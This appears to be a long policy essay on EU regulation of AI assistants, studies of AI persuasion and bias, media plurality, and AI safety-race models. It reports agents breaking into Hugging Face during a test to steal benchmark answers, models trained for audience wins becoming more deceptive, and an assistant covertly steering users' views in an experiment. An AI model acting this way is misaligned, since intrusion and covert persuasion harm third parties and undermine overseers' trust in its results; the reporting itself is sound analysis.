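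Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) conclude in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that a DMA designation no longer looks far-fetched. As of early December 2026, however, the Commission does not appear to have opened an investigation into such a designation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

ChatGPT already has duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and the risks that large online services create for society. The DSA's strictest rules apply to any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of the company's revenue or how long the service has been popular. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". Only Google Search, with 364 million users, and Bing, with 119 million, were already in that category.

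The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million monthly users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method used to produce them. The threshold is 45 million, so the result would change only if OpenAI's count were more than 3.5 times the true number.

OpenAI must now do the following:

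- It must assess the risks its service creates for elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' health, including before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
- It must take measures to reduce the risks it finds.
- It must submit to an independent audit every year.
- It must give approved outside researchers data with which to study the risks and judge its measures.
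- It must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in Europe in August 2026.

The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it fails to comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* sets the deadline at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land gives the end of December, which hardly differs, since four months from the end of August is the turn of the year. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which the Commission's deadline rules out.

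### A law about what people read

Suppose that before an election ChatGPT cites one party's website far more often than the others'. Even if the Commission had designated ChatGPT under the DMA, the ban on self-preferencing would not apply, because OpenAI would not be favouring a product of its own. Under the DSA, OpenAI has to consider whether its service could distort the election, and researchers can request data to check.

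The DSA also requires the assessment to cover media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law's research provisions to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Investigators don't need to find an excluded competitor before starting such an inquiry, so the DSA applies to steering much more directly than the DMA does.

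The law requires OpenAI to look for systemic risks and reduce them, but it sets no standard for a balanced answer. OpenAI itself writes the first assessment of those risks. A pattern of slanted answers about a referendum would probably count as a systemic risk, but an answer about heat pumps that leaves out the subsidy probably would not.

Enforcement can be slow, too. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. Researchers may also struggle to get data. By the end of 2025, they had sent Germany's regulator eight applications for access and withdrawn six, according to PPC Land.

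### Search and conversation

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers only from what its model learned in training. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a user who asks for the names of election candidates. The DSA should apply to that exchange, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though this is where ChatGPT could influence the user most.

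Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways that OpenAI's duty to assess risks could extend to ChatGPT's chat function. The duty covers "related systems" as well as the search engine itself, and the chat function may be such a system. Even if it is not, they argue, an assessment of search has to examine the model, because the model's design affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them.

The second argument is persuasive because the same model writes both kinds of answer. ChatGPT can also automatically determine whether a question needs a search, so on the narrow reading the user's legal protection could change from one reply to the next. OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, which would leave people with older information and no sources to check. The Commission has said the designation lets it investigate related systems, but it has not said whether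 the chat function is one of them.

The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan explains that OpenAI might have welcomed this because platform law generally protects a company from liability for what its users post. That classification would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's material, when OpenAI's own model generates them.

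### The 2026 review and the case for waiting

The European Commission considered the DMA's treatment of AI in its April 2026 review and decided not to ask to change the law. It called the DMA "fit for purpose" but said it would assess further whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. It also pointed to what the existing duties can already do. For example, Microsoft now lets people set the Copilot key on their keyboards to open a different AI service.

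The staff paper behind the review divides the responses to its AI consultation into three groups. Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, especially on access to operating systems and search data. A large number wanted to amend the law, for instance by adding generative AI to the list of core platform services or making gatekeepers share chat histories and even model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A smaller number, including gatekeepers and organisations affiliated with them, urged caution. According to the European Commission's summary, they argued that AI companies already compete strongly, that the services are too new to regulate, and that the sector lacks the features that let a few companies dominate other digital markets.

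The gatekeepers have an interest in this argument, since a rule for assistants would also apply to Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. But it has some force. ChatGPT gained almost 39 million monthly search users in the EU in less than a year, in a market where Google had seemed unassailable. If one newcomer could do that without help from the DMA, another might do the same to ChatGPT. Early duties might also fall hardest on the company that is putting the most pressure on Google.

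The argument for acting now is that people who have settled on an assistant and stored years of conversations in it are hard for rivals to win over. The three-year test makes the Commission wait for proof that a position is durable, and by then users have already formed the habits and stored the data that make it durable. The Commission found that parts of the AI industry share the economies of scale and network effects of older digital markets.

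The DMA allows a compromise that neither side of this debate seems to have discussed much. The Commission may designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will, and then apply only some of the duties. The available duties include data portability and interoperability but exclude search-data sharing and the ban on self-preferencing. The Commission could therefore require OpenAI to let people move their conversations to another assistant without making it give search records to Google. This looks like the most useful early step, because it would make leaving easier and would burden OpenAI little if the market is as competitive as the cautious camp believes.

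The larger proposals would take longer. Adding a category for AI models or chatbots requires new legislation, and the DMA took almost two years to pass after the Commission proposed it.

### Amazon, Microsoft and the clouds

Even rival assistants with their own apps and users depend on other companies for computing power. Few AI developers own enough data centres to train a large model or run it for millions of people, so most rent from cloud providers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Kirkwood. European providers have only about 15% of the European market.

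Microsoft and Google also run their own assistants, and Amazon has Alexa. A start-up that wants to compete with Copilot may therefore have to rent its servers from Microsoft, or from another company with an assistant to promote. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

The DMA has listed cloud computing as a core platform service from the start, but no provider said it met the thresholds when the Commission first designated gatekeepers in 2023. Cloud providers mostly sell to companies under large contracts, which makes it hard to count individual users. The Commission therefore began investigating on 18 November 2025 whether to designate AWS and Azure anyway, and it designated both on 8 December 2026. It could use the same route for ChatGPT.

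The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that AWS and Azure were designated because they are the largest clouds in the EU and have held leading positions for nearly two decades. Many businesses also reach their customers through them, and technical features that work only on one cloud make it difficult to leave. The Commission found that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing all of this. The two companies have until June 2027 to comply.

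The decision shows that the Commission can designate a service in little more than a year without relying on the user thresholds. The precedent applies less well to ChatGPT, because the Commission could point to two decades of leadership in cloud computing, and ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026.

### What the designation does for an AI developer

If a European start-up runs its assistant on Azure, Microsoft is no longer allowed to use the start-up's confidential data, such as how quickly its traffic is growing, to compete with it. This protection could matter a good deal, because a cloud provider can see a customer's success long before the public does.

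The start-up may gain less from the rules on switching. Kirkwood mentions a ban on obstructing moves between software services and a right to continuous data portability. But the DMA gives both protections to "end users", and a company that uses a cloud to serve its own customers is a "business user". Business users have a separate right to the data they generate, but legislators wrote few of the DMA's duties with clouds in mind. Engineers moving an assistant to another provider may also have to rewrite everything that relies on Azure's own tools, in addition to copying the data.

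The vertical interoperability duty does not help either, because it covers only operating systems and virtual assistants. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said on the day of the designations that the Commission was examining whether to extend interoperability to clouds, so that customers could more easily use several at once. *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she called AI and cloud the top priorities. A third investigation is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. It is due to produce a report by May 2027 and could lead to new duties.

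Some respondents to the Commission's consultation doubted that cloud markets would tip to one provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do compete for customers. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* disagrees. The institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, describes cloud infrastructure as essential to AI development and wants the Commission to investigate Google Cloud too. This request makes sense for AI assistants in particular because, with AWS and Azure designated, Google is the only one of the three that can host Gemini's competitors without any DMA duties towards them as a cloud provider.

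Dependence on a cloud provider affects which assistants survive and what they cost, but not normally what they tell people, because the provider rents out machines and does not write the answers. The greater danger for information is that several assistants could fail together. Someone who uses two assistants to avoid depending on one company may find that both need the same data centre. A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted schools, hospitals and police forces around the world.

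### Different assistants, same model

Relying on another company's model affects the answers an assistant gives. Microsoft's Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, and Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. A person who checks ChatGPT's advice against Copilot's may be consulting two versions of the same model. The answers can still differ, because each company adds its own instructions and may search a different index. But if training led the model to play down running costs, both assistants may well do so.

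The DMA does not list AI models as a core platform service. The cloud designations might cover some models indirectly, since Amazon and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. The Commission has not said whether a model sold this way counts as part of the cloud service.

The DSA has a similar gap. OpenAI must assess the risks of ChatGPT, but a small assistant that uses the same model has too few users for the strictest rules, so no one has to examine its answers in the same way. If OpenAI finds a fault and retrains the model to fix it, every app that adopts the new version will improve, but if it only changes ChatGPT's instructions, the other apps will keep the fault.

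## Whether more AI assistants means less steering

Even if people can easily choose among several AI assistants that run on different models, this will reduce steering only if users leave a company that slants its answers, or if the companies' slants offset one another. Experiments on persuasion, a measure of media power and some economic theory help show how likely either is.

### What one conversation can do

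*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to one side. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

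The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more convincing.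 A company could therefore steer people by carefully selecting true facts, and a fact-checker would find it hard to object.

Later work suggests the effects go beyond stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In these experiments, people had agreed to discuss politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to do it while they were asking about other things. A crude example came in May 2025, when Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were obviously out of place, but users might not notice a subtler attempt.

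Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler attempt. They built their own assistant, recruited 3,160 American voters and let them use it normally for four weeks. Then they divided the voters at random into three groups for eight more weeks:

- **Hidden persuasion:** The assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
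- **No persuasion:** The assistant stayed as it was.
- **One open conversation:** The assistant stayed as it was, but at the end these users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

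The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic connected to work and money and, midway through, added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Users who did see it mentioned changed their views only a little more, by about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

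Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. This lends some support to the idea that companies lose users when they slant answers, although the group sent about as many messages as the others. In the Bing experiment, by contrast, few people seemed to leave when researchers secretly reversed their search results.

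The study is reassuring about assistants that bring up politics uninvited, but less so about subjects that users raise themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media. Some had an assistant instructed to present social media favourably, and others got a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A householder who asks about heat pumps is in much the same position, because she has raised the subject and wants advice.

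Political questions of this kind are uncommon. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a developer could train a model to persuade. Even an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election if one company reached most voters and pushed them all the same way.

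### Counting attention instead of users

A company's number of users is a poor guide to that danger, because only some users check other sources. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) provides a better measure by defining a media company's power as its ability to make voters elect someone they would reject if reporting were unbiased.

In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item, drawn at random from the sources they follow. One company always backs candidate A, and all other sources report honestly. The company's attention share, *a*, is the fraction of remembered items that come from it. A voter who relies only on the company counts as one person toward that share, and a voter who divides their attention equally among four sources, including the company, counts as a quarter.

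Everyone who remembers the company's item votes for A. Suppose the better candidate, B, would have won a share *s* of the vote under honest reporting. Candidate A now gets *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*). Setting this to one-half and solving for B's original lead, 2*s* − 1, gives the largest lead that the company can overturn:

power = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1

To apply this to AI, suppose 4 million of a country's 10 million voters use one assistant for news and the other 6 million use honest sources.

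| What the 4 million users do | Attention share | Largest lead the company could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Use only this assistant | 40% | 67 points |
| Also use one honest source equally | 20% | 25 points |
| Also use three honest sources equally | 10% | 11 points |
| Also use a second assistant with the same slant | 40% for the pair | 67 points for the pair |

A conventional count would give the assistant 4 million users in every row. The last row follows Prat's suggestion to treat owners who share a political aim as one owner. The same reasoning applies to two assistants that run on the same slanted model, such as ChatGPT and Copilot when Copilot uses OpenAI's model.

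The figures are upper limits, calculated for an owner who cares only about the election and voters who neither suspect the slant nor switch. In a calibration based on studies of real media, Prat treats 91% of voters as immune, which would reduce the 67 points in the first row to less than 4. But a company with twice the attention share would still have about twice the power.

Some people are also less likely to multi-home, or use several competing services. Prat's essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports survey data from 36 countries in which older people, people with low incomes and people without a college education used fewer news sources. If they use assistants the same way, these groups, who are the easiest to mislead, will benefit least from having more assistants to choose from.

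### When biased assistants can serve the user well

The table assumes that the other sources are honest, but a user may have only biased assistants to choose from. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that she can still do almost as well as she would with a perfectly loyal assistant if her interests are roughly a weighted average of the companies' interests (in mathematical terms, if they lie approximately in the "convex hull" of the companies' interests).

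Their example is a doctor who consults assistants owned by drug companies. Each assistant is meant to help the patient recover but also to sell its owner's drug. In the invented numbers below, each company adds four points to its own drug.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Company A's score | Company B's score | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Drug B | 7 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
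| No drug | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the doctor has to choose between the two drugs, the condition holds. The average adds two points to each drug, so it still ranks drug B above drug A, as the doctor would.

The doctor tests both assistants and uses the one that serves her best. If both give poor advice, either company could win her over by offering the advice a loyal assistant would give. At least one company gains by doing so, because the average of the two companies' interests matches the doctor's. If both companies were better off with the poor advice, she would be too, and the advice would not be poor. If the match is off by up to some error ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

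This can fail, as in the third row, where the patient would be best off with no drug but the average ranks drug B first. No other weighting of the two companies puts "no drug" clearly ahead. Both companies want to sell something, so their biases no longer cancel out. Assistants that all earn commission from installers would have the same problem when advising a householder who should keep her boiler.

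Several biased advisers can still mislead the person they advise if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor calls everyone guilty. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge listens to both and still acquits half of the guilty. If the lawyers took each other into account, competition would push them to reveal the truth.

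The researchers also tested the averaging condition by giving one model 100 slightly different instructions. The best weighted combination of the model's opinions cut the error of the best single version by about half on ethical questions and by more than 70% on film ratings. But an unweighted average did worse than the best single version on films, so a user cannot rely on averaging two answers.

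The theory requires users to know how each assistant behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them, and it requires companies to anticipate one another. Few people assess an assistant in anything like this way before they start using it. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized".

### When competition rewards deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when audiences judge messages they can't check. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played customers, voters and readers with 20 personalities, who chose one message from each pair. They trained the two writing models on the winning messages and, in the more effective method, also on the audience's reasons. They then used GPT-4o to count deceptive messages.

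The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The table shows each model's results with the more effective method.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
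| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Only one test used real people instead of a simulated audience, and they preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The models were also far smaller than those behind the main assistants. They wrote single messages for strangers, while a company whose users return every day has more to lose by deceiving them.

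The two papers are compatible because the doctor in one chooses an assistant by what its advice does for her patients, while the simulated voters in the other choose whichever statement sounds better. Real users can be in either position, depending on the question. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, so competition should make assistants better at programming. Competition will do least to improve answers on questions where steering matters most, because a householder may learn only after a winter of bills that her heat pump was a mistake, and someone who asks about immigration may never discover what the answer left out.

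### Telling people what they already believe

In 2005 the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer modelled a similar problem in newspapers, whose readers they assumed enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. If all readers believe the same thing, competing newspapers slant their stories the same way, and competition only lowers the price. If readers disagree, each paper serves one side and slants towards it, possibly further than a single paper serving everyone would. Readers then get an accurate picture only if they read papers from both sides.

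Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2006. In their model, readers want the truth but cannot tell directly which newspapers are good, so they trust those that fit what they already think. Newspapers therefore slant towards their readers' beliefs to seem reliable. The slant shrinks when readers can later find out what happened, and competition reduces it because a rival may expose the error.

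Both theories explain slant by what readers want, though owners can matter too. Prat cites research that found coverage on Italian state television changed suddenly when Silvio Berlusconi came to power, but also a study that found no significant effect of owners on the slant of American newspapers.

Unlike a newspaper article, an AI assistant's answer can differ for each reader. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants' answers on abortion shifted towards the politics users had revealed. DeepSeek's answers varied most, from 0.09 to 8.21 across users, on a scale where higher numbers are more liberal. Mistral's stayed between 6.65 and 8.35. Grok also adapted but almost never gave a liberal answer, which fits its developer's stated political aims.

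This weakens the case for multi-homing. If two assistants adapt to a conservative user, she will see them agree and may take that as confirmation. She would learn more by asking one assistant to argue the other side than by asking a second assistant the same question.

### How different the assistants are

Comparing answers also helps less if different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered the multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting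 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some of this overlap arises because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, and students who fail an exam question tend to choose it too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that research on open-ended answers exaggerated how alike the models are, because it compared the similarity of answers to one question with that of answers to unrelated questions. They still found some similarity under a stricter comparison, but changing the instructions made the answers more varied.

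Shared factual errors do not prove shared political opinions, which researchers have measured separately. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions about issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, and Grok differed most from the others. On a scale where positive numbers mean support, Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that earlier studies placed most leading models left of centre, with mixed results for Grok.

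Such measurements are sensitive to how the prompts are written. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3's answers were 0.36 from neutral on average when the prompts followed a template, but 0.05 when a language model wrote them. Comparisons between models that received the same prompts are therefore more reliable than claims about how far any one model is from neutral.

If the Swedish results are roughly right, a fifth assistant that resembles the other four does little to reduce steering, even if its owner is independent. An assistant that leans the other way does much more, even if it is no more balanced than the rest, because users with views in between then have assistants leaning in each direction. A competition authority that only counts companies would miss this difference. The benefit also depends on the same people using both kinds of assistant. If conservatives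 choose Grok and liberals choose the others, the outcome will resemble Mullainathan and Shleifer's divided newspaper market.

### Letting users choose who ranks

Another approach would let people stay on a platform but choose who ranks what they see there. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed this in 2020 under the name "middleware". Outside services would sit between a large platform and its users and rank, label or filter the content. A user might have a medical charity rank posts about health and a newspaper rank posts about politics.

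Bluesky, a social network that competes with X, already offers something similar. Anyone can create a custom feed, which works in three steps:

1. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends a request to the feed's operator.
2. The operator's server selects posts by its own rules and returns an ordered list.
3. Bluesky fetches those posts and displays them.

One feed might show only posts about astronomy, and another might show everything from the user's friends, newest first. The technology works on a network designed for it. But Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook or Instagram, and new users start with the company's own feeds. The results from choice screens suggest that many will never switch to others.

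Middleware is harder to apply to an assistant, because there is no list of posts to reorder. An outside service could choose the web pages that the assistant draws on, for example by putting a consumer group's tests first when a user asks about heat pumps. It could also read the finished answer and add missing information, such as the subsidy. In both cases the assistant's model would still write the answer.

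With middleware, no single owner could move everyone in the same direction at once. Some people would certainly choose services that agree with them and end up in echo chambers, which is the usual objection, but they would be choosing the slant themselves. Middleware would therefore protect elections from a dominant company better than it would protect individuals from their own preferences.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Moderating content in dozens of languages is expensive, and it is unclear who would pay a small company to do it. If advertisers paid, the new service would have the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling. Using a second model to check every answer from an AI assistant would add computing costs and delay.

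It is hard to protect privacy while allowing middleware on services where people communicate privately. Bluesky mostly avoids the problem because its posts are public. On Facebook, a service that ranks one person's feed has to see posts that her friends shared only with their friends, and the people who wrote those posts never agreed to let the service see them. Conversations with an AI assistant include health and money worries, so a service that checks the assistant's answers would learn a great deal about the user. But she could consent for herself, which makes the problem easier to manage than on a social network.

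### Media-plurality law

Many democracies also have laws to protect media plurality, under which authorities consider how many independent owners supply the public with news. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts these laws with competition law, using the 2017 attempt by Rupert Murdoch's company 21st Century Fox to take over the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission approved the deal because it saw no harm to competition. The British government then had the CMA examine plurality. Sky had about 6% of the UK's attention to news and Murdoch's newspapers about 3%. The CMA recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News, and Fox never completed the takeover.

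Most plurality rules of this kind apply to mergers. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to assess how media mergers affect plurality. But OpenAI attracted ChatGPT's users without buying a news company, so such a review would not have limited ChatGPT's growth.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, applies whether or not there is a merger. It requires search engines, social networks and similar services to disclose their main ranking criteria, and bars those that strongly influence what people find from discriminating against journalistic content. Like Britain's fair-ranking rule, it mainly helps publishers whose work is hard to find, and is difficult to apply to sentences an assistant writes itself.

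A regulator could instead limit a company's share of attention, regardless of how the company had reached it. A company above the limit might have to admit outside ranking services or accept stricter audits. Measuring attention would cause disputes, though. An American court struck down a 2003 diversity index that gave equal weight to every outlet in the same medium in a city, so that *The New York Times* counted no more than the *Staten Island Advance*. Assistants make measurement harder in a new way. When one summarises a BBC report, both the BBC and the assistant's developer influence what the user reads, and a regulator would have to decide how to divide the attention between them.

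Audits would address slanted answers more directly. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what an assistant writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeatedly sending the same questions and watching for changes. The EU's risk-assessment rules for ChatGPT already entitle approved researchers to some of the data they would need. But assistants adapt to their users, so auditors would have to pose as many different kinds of people. A single neutral test account could miss a slant that only conservatives or only liberals see.

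## Safety races, cooperation between labs and political misuse of antitrust

Audits, limits on attention and orders to open platforms would give public authorities more power over AI companies. Some critics think these measures would make AI more dangerous, because companies under pressure from competitors would cut corners on safety and antitrust law could stop them from agreeing on safety precautions. Others fear that governments would use the power to influence information themselves.

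### A race that punishes caution

The argument about cutting corners has four premises:

1. The first company to build a much more powerful AI gains far more than the others.
2. Safety work slows a company down.
3. The more companies are racing, the less safety work each of them does.
4. Competition policy adds companies to the race.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model on the first two premises and derived the third for most cases. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0, so at *e*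 = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the losers as a disaster.

Suppose that μ and *e* are both 1, that two teams are racing, and that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. Winning is worth *s*, so the team's expected gain is 0.01 × *s*. The cut also adds a point to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

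With five teams, the same cut still adds about one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now wins only one race in five, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.01 × 0.2. The teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, with *n* teams, *s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety, *s*, only as far as it must to stay ahead, so *s* equals its lead divided by *e*. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer, so the leader takes more risk. The table gives the chance of disaster at *e* = 1.

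| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

At μ = 10, ability matters much more than cutting corners, and disasters become rarer. In one case, when teams know only their own capability, extra teams even reduce the risk of disaster, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

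### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have large numbers of users, so coming second is worth a lot. The model also leaves out customers who avoid a careless company and regulators who punish one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts every firm equally in the model. If it mainly hurt the company that caused it, losing the race would be less bad and teams would have less reason to cut corners.

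Other changes to the model's assumptions make extra teams look worse. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a lab in fourth place can also have a serious accident, so more labs means more chances of one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more labs shifts those resources towards speed.

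Having few competitors does not guarantee caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading model gets further ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, so the same two firms may do either under the same conditions. Pacing is more likely when safety research progresses faster and firms are more patient.

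### More labs or more ways to reach users?

The fourth premise is the weakest when applied to the orders on WhatsApp, Android and search data. In the race model, the teams are those building the most powerful AI. The WhatsApp order readmitted ChatGPT, whose developer was already in that race, and Poke, whose developer is not. The Android order covers features that help assistants reach users and act for them. The European search data may improve what a chatbot finds on the web, but recipients are not allowed to train general-purpose models on it.

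Even if an order added a sixth serious lab, the chance of disaster in the model would rise only from 83% to 86% when μ and *e* are 1 and everyone's capability is known. Most of the increase in risk comes earlier, as the number of teams grows from two to five.

The indirect effects work in opposite directions. More users bring more revenue, which can pay for training. Open distribution also increases the reward for having a better model, because a company whose users are captive gains less by improving. But a leader that cannot lock users in gains less from winning the race. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect, but it is probably small next to the other incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Being available as a contact in WhatsApp adds little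 to that.

A more realistic worry is that companies racing for a place on phones may release assistants that carry out tasks but cannot yet resist attacks. Android's certification scheme addresses part of that risk.

### What rivalry did to safety promises

The labs' conduct in 2025 and 2026 supports the second and third premises better than the fourth. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

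A company can also use a rival as a convenient excuse for doing what it already wanted to do. Still, both companies accepted some embarrassment by giving this reason publicly, and it is the one the race model predicts.

During an internal test in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on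 Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

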